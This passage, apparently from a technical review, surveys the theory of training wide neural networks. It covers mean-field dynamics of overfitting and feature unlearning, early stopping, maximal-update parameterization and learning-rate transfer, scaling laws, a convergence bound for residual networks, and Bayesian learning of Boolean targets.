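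Montanari and Urbani hold the ratio α = n/(Nd), the number of examples per hidden weight, fixed as the network grows. (This α is unrelated to the α of earlier sections.) At α = 0.3 the network has about 3.3 hidden weights for every example. With d = 200, as in some of their simulations, a network with 800 neurons gets 48,000 examples and one with 8,000 neurons gets 480,000. Networks of different widths compared at fixed α are therefore also trained on different amounts of data.

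They also multiply the gradient by n/d, so one unit of their time t equals α/2 units of the training time in earlier sections. This doesn't change any orders of magnitude while α is fixed, but it matters when we fix the data and vary only the width.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

In the mean-field limit with fresh examples, a neuron's velocity depends only on the current neuron distribution. When training reuses examples and n is comparable to d, the effect of the next step also depends on the path the weights have taken.

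Dynamical mean-field theory keeps track of this history. Physicists developed it for disordered magnets known as spin glasses, and *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes it as averaging out microscopic fluctuations to leave a low-dimensional description. Here it keeps N fixed and lets n and d grow in proportion. The individual weights remain random in this limit, but a few summary quantities do not:

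- the overlap s(t) = q·wᵢ(t) and the output weight a(t),
- the correlations wᵢ(t)·wⱼ(t′) between weights at two different times,
- the responses, which measure how much a small push to the weights at time t′ changes them at time t.

Because all the neurons start the same way, s and a are the same for each of them. The correlations and responses each take one form for a single neuron and another for a pair of different neurons, so with s and a there are six functions in all. Their equations contain integrals over the past, and N enters only as a parameter. Montanari and Urbani solve the equations numerically at several widths and work out what happens as N grows.

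A Gaussian approximation simplifies the problem. The error y − f(x) on a random example is a random function of the weights. The approximation replaces this function with a Gaussian one that has the same mean and covariance. This leaves the test error unchanged for any given weights, because the expected squared error depends only on the mean and covariance. But the training path can change, so the predictions need checking against real networks.

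### Three stages of training

Their main figure, for α = 0.3, shows three stages.

| Time t | Training and test error | Average output weight | Overlap with q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Fall together | Order 1 | Rises to order 1 |
| Between 1 and N | Gap grows but stays small | Between order 1 and √N | Starts to fall |
| Order N and beyond | Training error goes to zero, test error rises | Order √N | Falls to order 1/√N |

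In one of the paper's examples, the network has the same activation function as the target, so it can represent the target exactly. Let h(z) be the average product of two neurons' activations when their weight vectors have overlap z. Here h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6, so the target has a linear part of squared size 0.9 and a cubic part of squared size 1/6. The noise level is τ = 0.3.

In the first stage, the network follows the ordinary mean-field limit, which for this problem reduces to

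ds/dt = αa(1 − s²)[h′(s) − a s h′(s²)],

da/dt = α[h(s) − a h(s²)].

At the start s = 0, and the linear part of the target makes it grow. Both s and a then tend to 1. When both equal 1, every neuron points along q and the network computes the target. The squared test error falls from 1.16 to 0.09, the variance of the noise, and the training error falls with it.

In a finite network the output weights keep growing slowly after this. Montanari and Urbani calculated the corrections of order 1/N to the limit and found that they grow in proportion to t. The output weight rises by about a\*t/N for some constant a\* > 0, while the overlap falls. In the example, s falls by 0.76% for every 1% that a rises. This keeps a·h(s), the correlation between the network's output and the target, constant to first order, so the test error hardly changes at this stage. Once t is of order N, the correction is no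 longer small and the mean-field description is no longer accurate.

### Why fitting the noise takes so long

By the norm bound, a network can fit noise only if the average size of its output weights is at least of order τ√(n/d), which equals τ√(αN). With α = τ = 0.3 and constants set to one, this lower bound is 4.6 at N = 800 and 46 at N = 80,000.

The weights also grow more slowly in a wider network. A single neuron has only d weights to adjust, so its correlation with the noise in n labels is at most about τ√(d/n) = τ/√(αN). The output weight grows at a rate of α times this correlation, or τ√α/√N. With a hundred times as many neurons, the weights must become ten times larger but grow ten times more slowly, so fitting the noise takes a hundred times as long.

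Montanari and Urbani tested this on labels that were pure noise, with τ = 0.6 and a₀ = 1. There is nothing to learn in this case, and the theory again gives three time scales:

- At times of order one, the neurons shift slightly so that their contributions cancel and the network outputs nearly zero.
- At times of order √N, the neurons turn through large angles and the output weights begin to grow, but the training error hardly changes. Each neuron moves like a particle sliding downhill on a sphere with a random landscape, a standard spin-glass model.
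- At times of order N, the output weights reach order √N and the training error falls to zero.

For this activation function and α = 0.3, the paper's formula gives a growth rate of about 0.22/√N between the last two time scales. At this rate, an output weight takes about 130 units of time to grow by one at N = 800, and about 1,300 at N = 80,000.

Real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent closely matched the numerical solutions, despite the Gaussian approximation. When Montanari and Urbani plotted a/√N against t/N, the curves for different widths nearly coincided. The training error at any moment was also close to the error the network would eventually reach if its output weights were frozen at their current size. The output weights therefore limit how much noise the network can fit. This limit rises slowly, and the hidden weights quickly adjust to it. Whether this match becomes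 exact in very wide networks is an open problem.

### What the network forgets

Montanari and Urbani use the term "feature unlearning" for the loss of alignment with q. In their numerical solutions, the product a·s stays close to 1 while a grows to order √N and s shrinks to order 1/√N. The degree-k part of the target contributes to the output in proportion to a·sᵏ, so the linear part keeps its size but the cubic part shrinks like s², or 1/N. The network ends with the test error of a kernel method, which learns only the linear part when n is proportional to d.

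In the example, the formula for the final squared test error is approximately

0.09 + 1/6 + γ²/6, with γ = a/√N.

The first term is the noise, the second is the forgotten cubic part, and the third comes from the large output weights needed to fit the noise. The theory gives a final γ below 0.51, so the error ends between 0.26 and 0.30, about three times its value at the end of the first stage.

Lazy initialization leads to nearly the same error without passing through the good solution. Suppose the output weights start at γ₀√N, which is kernel scaling. Within a time of order 1/N, the hidden weights move by only about 1/√N and the network learns the linear part, bringing the test error to 0.26 + γ₀²/6. At times of order one, the hidden weights turn substantially, but at right angles to q, so the training error falls while the test error stays the same. If γ₀ is large enough, the training error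 reaches zero at this stage. Otherwise the output weights must first grow, which again takes a time of order N. Early stopping doesn't help much because the test error never gets near 0.09.

### Two rigorous bounds on the time of overfitting

Montanari and Urbani also prove two results about the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. Both assume Gaussian inputs, a target that changes at a bounded rate and initial weights chosen independently of the data.

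The first result limits the growth of the output weights. Gradient flow never raises the training error, so the force on each output weight stays bounded and |aᵢ(t)| ≤ a₀ + a₁t, where a₁ doesn't depend on the width. If the activation function is bounded and has a bounded slope, the norm bound then gives

test error − training error ≤ C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√N

with high probability. The gap is therefore small as long as t is well below N^(1/4).

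The second result also requires a bounded target, a smoother activation function, equal initial output weights and uniformly random initial directions. The network's weights and test error then stay close to the values given by the limiting equations up to a time of order (log N)^(1/3). The difference is at most of order 1/√N + 1/√d, times an arbitrarily small power of N.

The table compares these times with the predicted one, with all constants set to one.

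| Time | N = 800 | N = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network provably follows the limit, (log N)^(1/3) | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Gap provably small, N^(1/4) | 5.3 | 17 |
| Predicted start of overfitting, N | 800 | 80,000 |

The proofs therefore don't cover a large range of times. They also don't show that overfitting ever happens. The claim that it does is based on the approximate theory and the simulations.

### Early stopping and width

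At fixed α and small initialization, a wider network overfits later in training, seemingly because it also has more data in this comparison. Montanari and Urbani note that one would naively expect the opposite, since a larger network can fit noise more easily. In the training time used in earlier sections, a time t of order N becomes αN/2, or n/(2d), which doesn't depend on the width. Doubling the number of examples should therefore delay overfitting, but adding only neurons should make little difference once the network is wide.

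Their analysis at fixed n/d supports this. They again used pure noise, with τ = 1, but held every output weight at 1. Such a network can fit the noise only if n/d is below a threshold, which approaches about 1.18 as the width grows. At d = 200, that is about 236 examples. With more examples, the training error stays above zero however many neurons the network has. Below the threshold, the time needed to fit the noise is proportional to N on their clock. Since α now shrinks like 1/N, the ordinary training time does not depend on N.

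The first rigorous bound leads to the same conclusion about sample complexity. Its factor 1/√N comes from √(d/n), and in ordinary training time the output weights grow at a rate that doesn't depend on N or n. The gap is therefore at most of order √(d/n) at every width if training stops at a fixed time. If the limiting equation learns the target by that time, order d examples are enough for any sufficiently wide network, even though training reuses them.

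This can fail if training runs to convergence. With 60,000 noisy examples and d = 200, a network with 100 neurons has 20,000 hidden weights, generally too few to fit every label exactly. A network with 1,000 neurons has 200,000, so α = 0.3, and according to the theory it fits all the labels and loses its fit to the cubic part of the target. Collecting more data doesn't help if the network grows in proportion. In the example above, the final test error stays between 0.26 and 0.30 however large n and N become together, while stopping at the end of the first stage gives an error of about 0.09.

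The stopping time doesn't have to be precise, because the test error stays roughly constant between the end of feature learning and the start of overfitting. This interval gets longer as n/d grows. In practice, one can monitor the error on held-out examples and stop training when it starts to rise.

### Objections and later tests

The weakest part of the argument is the step from the simplified equations to real networks. Martin and colleagues, who use the same kind of theory for quadratic networks, stress that several steps in their calculation are not rigorous, though other researchers have proved such equations exact in several models. Montanari and Urbani's network also has exact equations that avoid the Gaussian approximation, but they are much harder to analyse at large N. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) works toward a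 rigorous description of gradient descent on the training error for a broader class of networks.

Another restriction is that the theory takes n and d to infinity before increasing N, so it describes networks that are wide but still much narrower than the input dimension. Martin and colleagues believe that no finite set of summary quantities is enough when the width grows along with d.

The data are also unusually simple. The target depends on one direction of the input, and its linear part starts the neurons moving towards that direction. Targets with several relevant directions can need a training time that grows like log d, and Montanari and Urbani leave the full analysis of such targets to future work. They also don't analyse weight decay, which would directly oppose the growth of the output weights that makes overfitting possible.

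Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, found that feature unlearning also occurs in one-pass training, where every batch is new and the network can't overfit, so reusing noisy examples is not its only cause. They start all the output weights at the same positive value. In one of their examples, the activation function and the target have linear parts of the same sign but quadratic parts of opposite sign. While the output weights stay positive, any quadratic part the network produces has the wrong sign. Its size is proportional to a·s², so making s smaller while keeping a·s fixed removes the unwanted part and preserves the linear one.

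This happens in the infinite-width limit, so adding neurons doesn't prevent it. In this example, the overlap falls like t^(−1/3) if the initial output weight is large enough. The test error also falls, unlike in Montanari and Urbani's case, but only to the value for lazy training. More generally, Imai and colleagues prove that unlearning can occur when the network has a low-degree nonlinear part that the target lacks or has with the opposite sign.

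They also trained real networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons on batches of 10,000 examples with d = 10,000. As predicted, the overlap slowly decayed and the output weights grew, although finite width and random batches caused visible fluctuations. Early stopping can therefore preserve learned features even when there is no noise to overfit, but the held-out error would not reveal this decay because it never rises.

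*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) also predicts the separation between learning and overfitting for systems in which a network controls how a state changes over time, but doesn't test this. There is more evidence for diffusion models, which learn to generate new data by removing noise. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that they begin to generalize after a time that doesn't depend on n, and begin to memorize their training examples after a time proportional to n divided by the width. More data delays memorization there too, but a wider network starts memorizing sooner on the same data.

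## Deeper networks at practical widths

Most of the results so far concern networks with one hidden layer and targets with a simple known structure. Experiments with deeper networks on images and text show that training often follows a path that barely depends on width. The width needed for this depends on the task and on how long training lasts.

### Averages in every layer

Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to extend mean-field scaling to several layers by turning every sum over neurons into an average. With N neurons in each hidden layer and no offsets, a four-layer network computes

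h₁ = W₁x, h₂ = W₂σ(h₁)/N, h₃ = W₃σ(h₂)/N, f(x) = a·σ(h₃)/N.

Each entry of W₂ contributes 1/N of the input to one neuron, and that neuron contributes about 1/N of the output. Its gradient is therefore of order 1/N², so the learning rate for W₂ needs a factor of N² instead of N. The same holds for W₃.

A neuron in the second hidden layer has one weight for every neuron in the first, so in the infinite-width limit no finite list of numbers describes it. Nguyen instead describes it with a function that gives its average weight on each kind of first-layer neuron. Nguyen's derivation is not rigorous. The loss is also generally no longer convex in the neuron distributions.

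Nguyen tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The four-layer networks had 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 neurons in each hidden layer, which gave them between about 0.1 million and 6.4 million weights. The learning curves of the wider networks nearly coincided. The same happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, even when the networks overfitted. One CIFAR-10 network with 800 neurons per layer misclassified about 43% of the test images, compared with 90% for random guessing. Training reused the images, so these experiments support the claim that wide networks follow a common training path, but they don't test how many fresh examples are needed.

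In these runs, the weights after the first layer started with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Weights usually start with mean zero, but *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) proves that with four or more layers, an infinitely wide network started this way stays at its initialization. An average of N independent terms with mean zero vanishes as N goes to infinity. The gradient for a weight is the product of a signal from the input side and a signal from the output side. For every weight in a four-layer ReLU network, at least one of these signals has passed through such an average, so all the gradients vanish in the limit.

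A nonzero mean avoids this, but then all the weights in a middle layer receive the same update in the limit. Hajjar and colleagues found in image classification experiments that this hurts learning.

### Maximal-update parameterization

Yang and Hu (2020) avoid the problem in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* by scaling the initial weights and their updates differently. The initial weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so N such products add up to about √N times the size of one. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the N contributions from the updates reinforce each other and add up to about N times the size of one.

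Weights between hidden layers can therefore start at size 1/√N but should change by only about 1/N. At N = 10,000, each weight starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%, yet the total input to the neuron changes by order one.

The resulting rule, the maximal-update parameterization (μP), lets every layer change as much as possible without making the activations or the output grow with N. The follow-up paper *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives it in the following form, leaving out constants.

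| Weights | Initial size | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | N | 1 |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√N | 1 | 1/N |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |

Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the last column also shows how far the weights move.

With one hidden layer, the table's middle row does not apply, and the rule is the same as mean-field scaling. Substituting vᵢ = aᵢ/N turns the average (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) into the sum Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x). The new output weights vᵢ start at size 1/N. When aᵢ and wᵢ move by ε, vᵢ moves by ε/N and wᵢ by ε, as in the table.

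Yang and Hu also prove a dichotomy for a family of scaling rules that includes μP and kernel scaling. If a rule keeps training stable and lets the infinitely wide network learn, the network either changes its hidden features or trains with a fixed kernel, but not both. PyTorch's default scaling leads to a fixed kernel, because it needs a learning rate of order 1/N to stay stable. Real networks with this scaling can still learn features, because their width is finite.

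These results hold when the number of training steps stays fixed as N grows, and the theory doesn't determine how many steps a given task needs.

### Why learning rates carry over

If training approaches a limit as N grows, so does the curve of final loss against learning rate, and the best learning rate should approach a fixed value. *Tensor Programs V* compares this to choosing a multiplier c for a sum of N random numbers. The best c shrinks like 1/√N, but the best value of c√N approaches a constant, which we can find with a small N and reuse with a large one. The learning rate under μP corresponds to c√N in this comparison.

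The paper tested this on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. In a larger test, *Tensor Programs V* tuned settings on a language model with 40 million parameters and used them for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it. Later work, summarized in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), extended μP to other architectures and optimizers.

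A learning rate can carry over between widths even when the loss still depends on width. If finite width smoothly changes the curve of loss against learning rate by a small amount ε, the lowest point shifts by about ε. The curve is flat there, so keeping the old learning rate raises the loss by only about ε² above the new minimum. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) derives a bound of this form, under some assumptions, for networks without an activation function. For deeper networks of this kind, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero limit as width grows.

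Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found the same pattern in small language models. They trained four-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was close to optimal at every width, while the reducible part of the loss fell with width N like N^(−0.52). At that rate, a network 16 times as wide has about a quarter of the reducible loss.

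To explain this, they separated the 60 directions in each weight matrix that changed the loss most at each step from the rest. The leading directions produced most of the improvement, and nearly the same amount at every width. The benefit of extra width came from the remaining directions, especially late in training. Those directions had little effect on the best learning rate.

This doesn't always work, even under μP. Ghosh and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether a 64-dimensional Gaussian input is longer than the median length. The best learning rate kept increasing with width, so tuning a narrow network had no clear advantage over tuning the wide one. They suspect that this target needs too many neurons for networks of practical width to behave like the infinite-width network. The two Gaussian classes of Mei and colleagues are easier to tell apart because their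 lengths hardly overlap, whereas here many inputs lie close to the threshold.

Other measurements on language models mostly suggest that the best learning rate transfers across widths. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), the best learning rate at width 128 was also nearly the best at widths up to 1,024, with a difference in loss of at most 0.8%. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied models that use only some of their subnetworks for each token and found that the best rate rose slightly with width. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting the weight decay.

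### Where training curves agree

A more direct test is to train networks of different widths on the same task and compare their learning curves. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) does this under μP, mainly using each training example only once.

| Task | Length of training | Width needed for nearly identical curves |
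|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small generated images | One pass over 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | Four passes, with images randomly altered | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text | One pass | About 4,000 |

Width here means the number of channels per layer in the image networks and the length of the vector representing each token in the transformers. All three widths are within the range people use in practice. Wide enough networks also produced nearly the same outputs on individual test examples and developed similar hidden features. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency under kernel scaling.

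On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Wider networks kept up for longer, so the width needed to stay near the limit grows with the length of training.

Random initial weights explain only part of this gap. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes this randomness, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues attribute the rest to the narrow network's tangent kernel, under which more of the target lies along directions that are learned slowly. They showed this most clearly for small networks in lazy training and found a similar pattern in the final kernels of the networks trained on CIFAR-5m.

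Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and on text closely fitted C·N^(−β) + D, with a different exponent β for each task. Both exponents differed significantly from 1, the value expected if the networks were close enough to the mean-field limit for a small correction to describe them.

These curves also provide evidence about sample complexity, because two networks with the same loss after every number of fresh examples need the same number of examples to reach any given loss. But the evidence covers only the tasks, widths and losses in the experiment, and it doesn't explain how the number of examples depends on the task. The proofs for two-layer networks include a calculation of how fast the limiting equation learns the target, but there is no comparable calculation for photographs or text.

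### Why wider models keep improving

Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. They seem to conflict with independence from width, because larger models reliably do better. A formula used by Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, shows how both can be true. Leaving out constant factors, the loss after n training tokens is

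L = L₀ + n^(−β) + p^(−γ),

where p is the number of parameters and L₀ is the loss that no amount of data or parameters removes. Reaching a loss of L₀ + ℓ therefore takes

n = (ℓ − p^(−γ))^(−1/β)

tokens, if p is large enough to reach it at all. The table uses β = γ = ½ for illustration, with n and p in arbitrary units.

| Parameters p | Tokens to reach ℓ = 0.02 | Tokens to reach ℓ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
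| 10,000 | 10,000 | Never reached |
| 1 million | 2,770 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2,525 | 277,000 |
| Infinite | 2,500 | 250,000 |

Growing from 1 million to 100 million parameters reduces the tokens needed by only 9% for the easier goal, but by 72% for the harder one. A model that is practically infinite for one goal can therefore be much too small for another. In this example, reducing ℓ tenfold means a model must be 100 times larger to count as large enough, and a smaller γ would raise that size further.

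People who train large models also tend to increase model size and data together. Computation is proportional to np, and for a fixed compute budget the loss is lowest when βn^(−β) = γp^(−γ). The two terms of the loss then stay in a fixed ratio, so at any budget the best model is small enough that its size still affects the loss. For transformers trained on chess games, Qiu and colleagues estimated that the best number of tokens grows like p^1.02.

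Vyas and colleagues' results hold training time fixed, so they don't cover this kind of joint growth. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 and plotted each model's reducible loss, relative to its final value, against the fraction of training completed. The curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different widths differed less, for much of training, than curves from repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds.

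The formula explains why the curves have the same shape when the learning rate is constant. At the end of training, n^(−β) and p^(−γ) stay in proportion, so p cancels when we divide by the final loss. Correct scaling matters too, since replacing μP with a learning rate that doesn't change with width made the curves stop matching in seven-layer networks.

The formula fits early training less well. It implies that the gap between two models stays constant over time, but Vyas and colleagues found almost no gap at the start. Qiu and colleagues left the first billion tokens out of their fit.

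### A convergence theorem for residual networks

In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole network. Transformers have the same structure. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study networks with L blocks, each of which is a two-layer network with N hidden neurons, and a running vector with E entries. They prove that after a fixed number of gradient steps, the network differs from its infinite limit, with high probability, by at most a constant times

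1/L + √(E/(LN)) + 1/√E.

The term 1/L is the error from using separate blocks instead of continuous change through the network. The middle term is the random error from averaging over finitely many hidden neurons. It contains the product LN because neurons in all the blocks contribute to the same running vector. The last term comes from the finite length of that vector.

In practice, N is often a fixed multiple of E. In the Llama 3 language models, for example, it is between 3 and 4 times E. Making such a network wider reduces only the last term. If L = 32, N = 4E and the constants are set to one, the other two terms are about 0.03 and 0.09 at any width. Reaching this limit therefore requires more depth as well as more width.

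With p parameters, the best choice of L, N and E gives an error of order p^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. In small experiments with 15 gradient steps on 10 examples, the error in the running vector followed the predicted rate. The error in the output fell faster, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that its best rate is p^(−1/5), which would reduce the factor from 64 to 32.

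The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, clipped gradients and N at least proportional to E. The analysis also applies formally to transformers if the vectors that attention compares have a bounded length. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for transformers as the depth and the number of attention heads grow, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the input.

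The residual-network theorem compares a network with its limit on a fixed training set. It doesn't bound the error on new data, so it doesn't bound sample complexity. Its constants also grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and the number of training examples, although Chaintron and colleagues think the dependence on the number of examples could be much weaker. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem addresses sample complexity in networks with several layers, but for Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

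## Bayesian networks on Boolean inputs

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on Bayesian learning also shows that, when every input coordinate is +1 or −1, a very wide mean-field network can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when some network of polynomial size computes that target. A simpler 2024 result of the same kind still depends on the width.

### Guess and check

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analyse guess and check, a method that draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. With more than a few dozen examples, the search takes too long to be practical. But in earlier small experiments, the networks it found generalized about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

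Suppose a small network, the teacher, produces the labels, and let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. Such a network always passes the check, so the search needs at most about 1/p draws on average. A network with an error rate above ε passes the check on n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p candidates is this bad and still passes is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. The exact result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is below ε if

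n ≥ [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε.

To bound p, suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A two-layer network with N neurons and no offsets matches a teacher with k neurons if k of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and the others have output weight zero, whatever their input weights. This fixes kd input weights and N output weights, so log(1/p) is at most (kd + N) log Q. Counting all the parameters gives (d + 1)N log Q instead.

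The table uses d = 40, k = 3, Q = 16, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence.

| Width N | Examples, guess and check | Examples, counting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 26,000 | 910,000 |
| 8,000 | 225,000 | 9.1 million |
| 80,000 | 2.2 million | 91 million |

The saving is large, but the bound still grows in proportion to N. It grows faster in deeper networks, because every neuron that reproduces one of the teacher's must have zero weight on all the extra neurons in the layer below. If the teacher has 100 neurons in a layer, each extra neuron below it adds 100 weights that must be fixed. Giving each neuron a scale factor that can switch it off reduces that number to two.

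Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated that a ResNet18 with 30% error on ImageNet would fit the bound if a teacher with about 241,000 parameters existed, but nobody knows whether one does. They prove a similar bound for continuous weights, provided the inputs keep a minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons switch. With Gaussian inputs, this angle was so small that the bound was no better than the one for quantized weights.

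Part of the growth with N is probably real. If the random weights have mean zero, the output of a very wide random network is close to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Keeping only the functions that fit the labels amounts to using a fixed kernel, which needs far too many examples to learn parities. Guess and check uses only the sign of the output, so dividing by N instead of √N has no effect. Vaintrob and Hänni use the squared error, which depends on this prefactor.

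### The prior cost of a target

Their network has a fixed number of layers L, with N neurons in each hidden layer. The prior, which is the distribution of the weights before learning, makes them all independent and Gaussian. Sums over a hidden layer have the prefactor 1/√N, except in the output, which is an average over the last hidden layer. Let R be the population risk and R̂ the training error. The learner draws its weights θ from the tempered posterior, also called the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to

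(prior density of θ) · e^(−NβR̂(θ)).

The number β sets how much weight the learner gives to a good fit. A standard Bayesian calculation with Gaussian label noise of variance v has nR̂/(2v) in the exponent, so this learner behaves as if v = n/(2Nβ). With n and β fixed, a wider network therefore corresponds to assuming less noise in the same labels. For n = 10,000 and β = 180, the assumed variance is 0.035 at N = 800 and 0.00035 at N = 80,000.

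The exponent contains N because the prior's resistance to learning also grows with N. The toy case of linear neurons w·x and the label y = x₁ shows this. The risk there is |m − e₁|², where m is the average weight vector. If each input weight has variance 1/d, each coordinate of m has variance 1/(dN), and for large N

Pr(R ≤ ε) ≈ e^(−Nd(1 − √ε)²/2).

With d = 40 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is −16.2N, so the probability is about 10^(−5,600) at N = 800 and about 10^(−56,000) at N = 8,000.

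Vaintrob and Hänni call this cost the reduced entropy:

s(ε) = the limit of −(1/N) log Pr(R ≤ ε) as N grows,

or the upper limit, if the sequence doesn't converge. The probability is under the prior. In the toy case, nearly all of the accurate networks have the same structure: every neuron's first weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0.9 instead of zero. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is 40 · 0.9²/2 = 16.2, which is the reduced entropy. Under kernel scaling the probability of a small risk would not shrink with N, so the cost per neuron would tend to zero and the neurons could keep their prior distribution.

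The reduced entropy also determines how large β must be. The Gibbs posterior minimizes the average training error plus 1/(Nβ) times the KL divergence from the prior. If networks with training error at most ε have prior probability e^(−Ns), restricting the prior to them makes this sum at most ε + s/β. The posterior's average training error is therefore also at most ε + s/β. With β = 100s, this bound is ε + 0.01 at any width.

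For two-layer networks, the Gibbs posterior is also the distribution that noisy gradient descent with weight decay converges to when run long enough with tiny steps. The noise level λ of mean-field Langevin dynamics corresponds to 1/β.

### The theorem

The inputs are uniform over all 2^d combinations of +1 and −1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain no noise. The activation function is bounded, changes at a bounded rate and isn't a polynomial, and the neurons have trainable offsets. A sigmoid qualifies and a ReLU doesn't. For a family of targets, one for each d, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that these statements are equivalent:

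- At infinite width, the Gibbs posterior reaches a small population risk from polynomially many examples.
- At some width polynomial in d, it does the same.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small population risk.
- The reduced entropy is at most polynomial in d.

The number β must also be polynomial in d.

The parity of all d inputs, or of any unknown subset of them, satisfies these conditions because about d sigmoid neurons are enough to compute it. A random labelling of the inputs almost never satisfies them. At d = 40, it consists of about 1.1 trillion independent labels, far more than a small network can store. A network with enough neurons can still memorize every label, so the reduced entropy is finite for every target, but the general bound on it is a power of 2^d.

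A learner with unlimited computing time could get a similar guarantee by searching directly for a small network that fits the data. For quantized weights, Buzaglo and colleagues give a bound that does not depend on N for a learner that picks the fitting network with the fewest nonzero weights. The Gibbs posterior has no such built-in preference, and its networks have infinitely many neurons. The theorem shows that it still does as well as the direct search, up to a power of d.

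### Cloning a small network into a wide one

A target that a small network computes has low reduced entropy. To prove this, Vaintrob and Hänni copy the small network into a wide one.

Take a hidden layer with two neurons, and suppose their activations on some input are 0.6 and −0.2. A neuron in the next hidden layer reads them with weights 1 and 2, so it receives

(1 · 0.6 − 2 · 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.14.

Now replace each of the two neurons with 400 copies, so that N = 800, and divide the weights by √400 = 20. The neuron in the next layer receives

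(400 · 0.05 · 0.6 − 400 · 0.1 · 0.2)/√800 = 4/√800 ≈ 0.14,

the same as before. The output doesn't change either, because it is an average over the last hidden layer.

An exact copy has probability zero under a continuous prior, so the construction allows each relevant quantity to be off by a small amount ρ. Each neuron in the second layer has 800 incoming weights, but only two combinations of them matter, namely the sums over the two groups of copies. The other 798 multiply differences between copies, so they would have no effect if the copies were identical and add only a little noise when the copies differ slightly. They can therefore keep their random values from the prior without making the construction less probable.

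The negative log-probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within ρ of a value t is about log(1/ρ) + t²/2. With two hidden layers and k neurons per layer in the small network, the construction fixes about d + k + 1 such variables per neuron. At d = 40, k = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the total is about 43 · 4.6 ≈ 200 per neuron, plus the terms for the sizes of the weights. This total is the same at N = 800 and N = 80,000. The reduced entropy is therefore at most polynomial in k and d.

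Cloning keeps the extra neurons active, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues switch them off. When a network's output is an average over its neurons, switching most of them off shrinks the output unless the remaining weights grow with N.

### Subsampling a wide network

The converse is harder. Given an infinitely wide network with low reduced entropy, Vaintrob and Hänni construct a network of polynomial width that gives nearly the same output on every input.

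With one hidden layer, choosing neurons at random is enough. Suppose the output weights are at most A in magnitude and the activations at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over N₀ randomly chosen neurons is more than δ away from the infinite network's output at a given input with probability at most 2e^(−N₀δ²/(2A²)). To cover all 2^d inputs with 99% confidence, N₀ must be at least

(2A²/δ²)(d log 2 + log 200).

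For A = 5, δ = 0.1 and d = 40, the width is about 165,000 neurons, and there are 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Doubling d to 80 squares the number of inputs but less than doubles the width.

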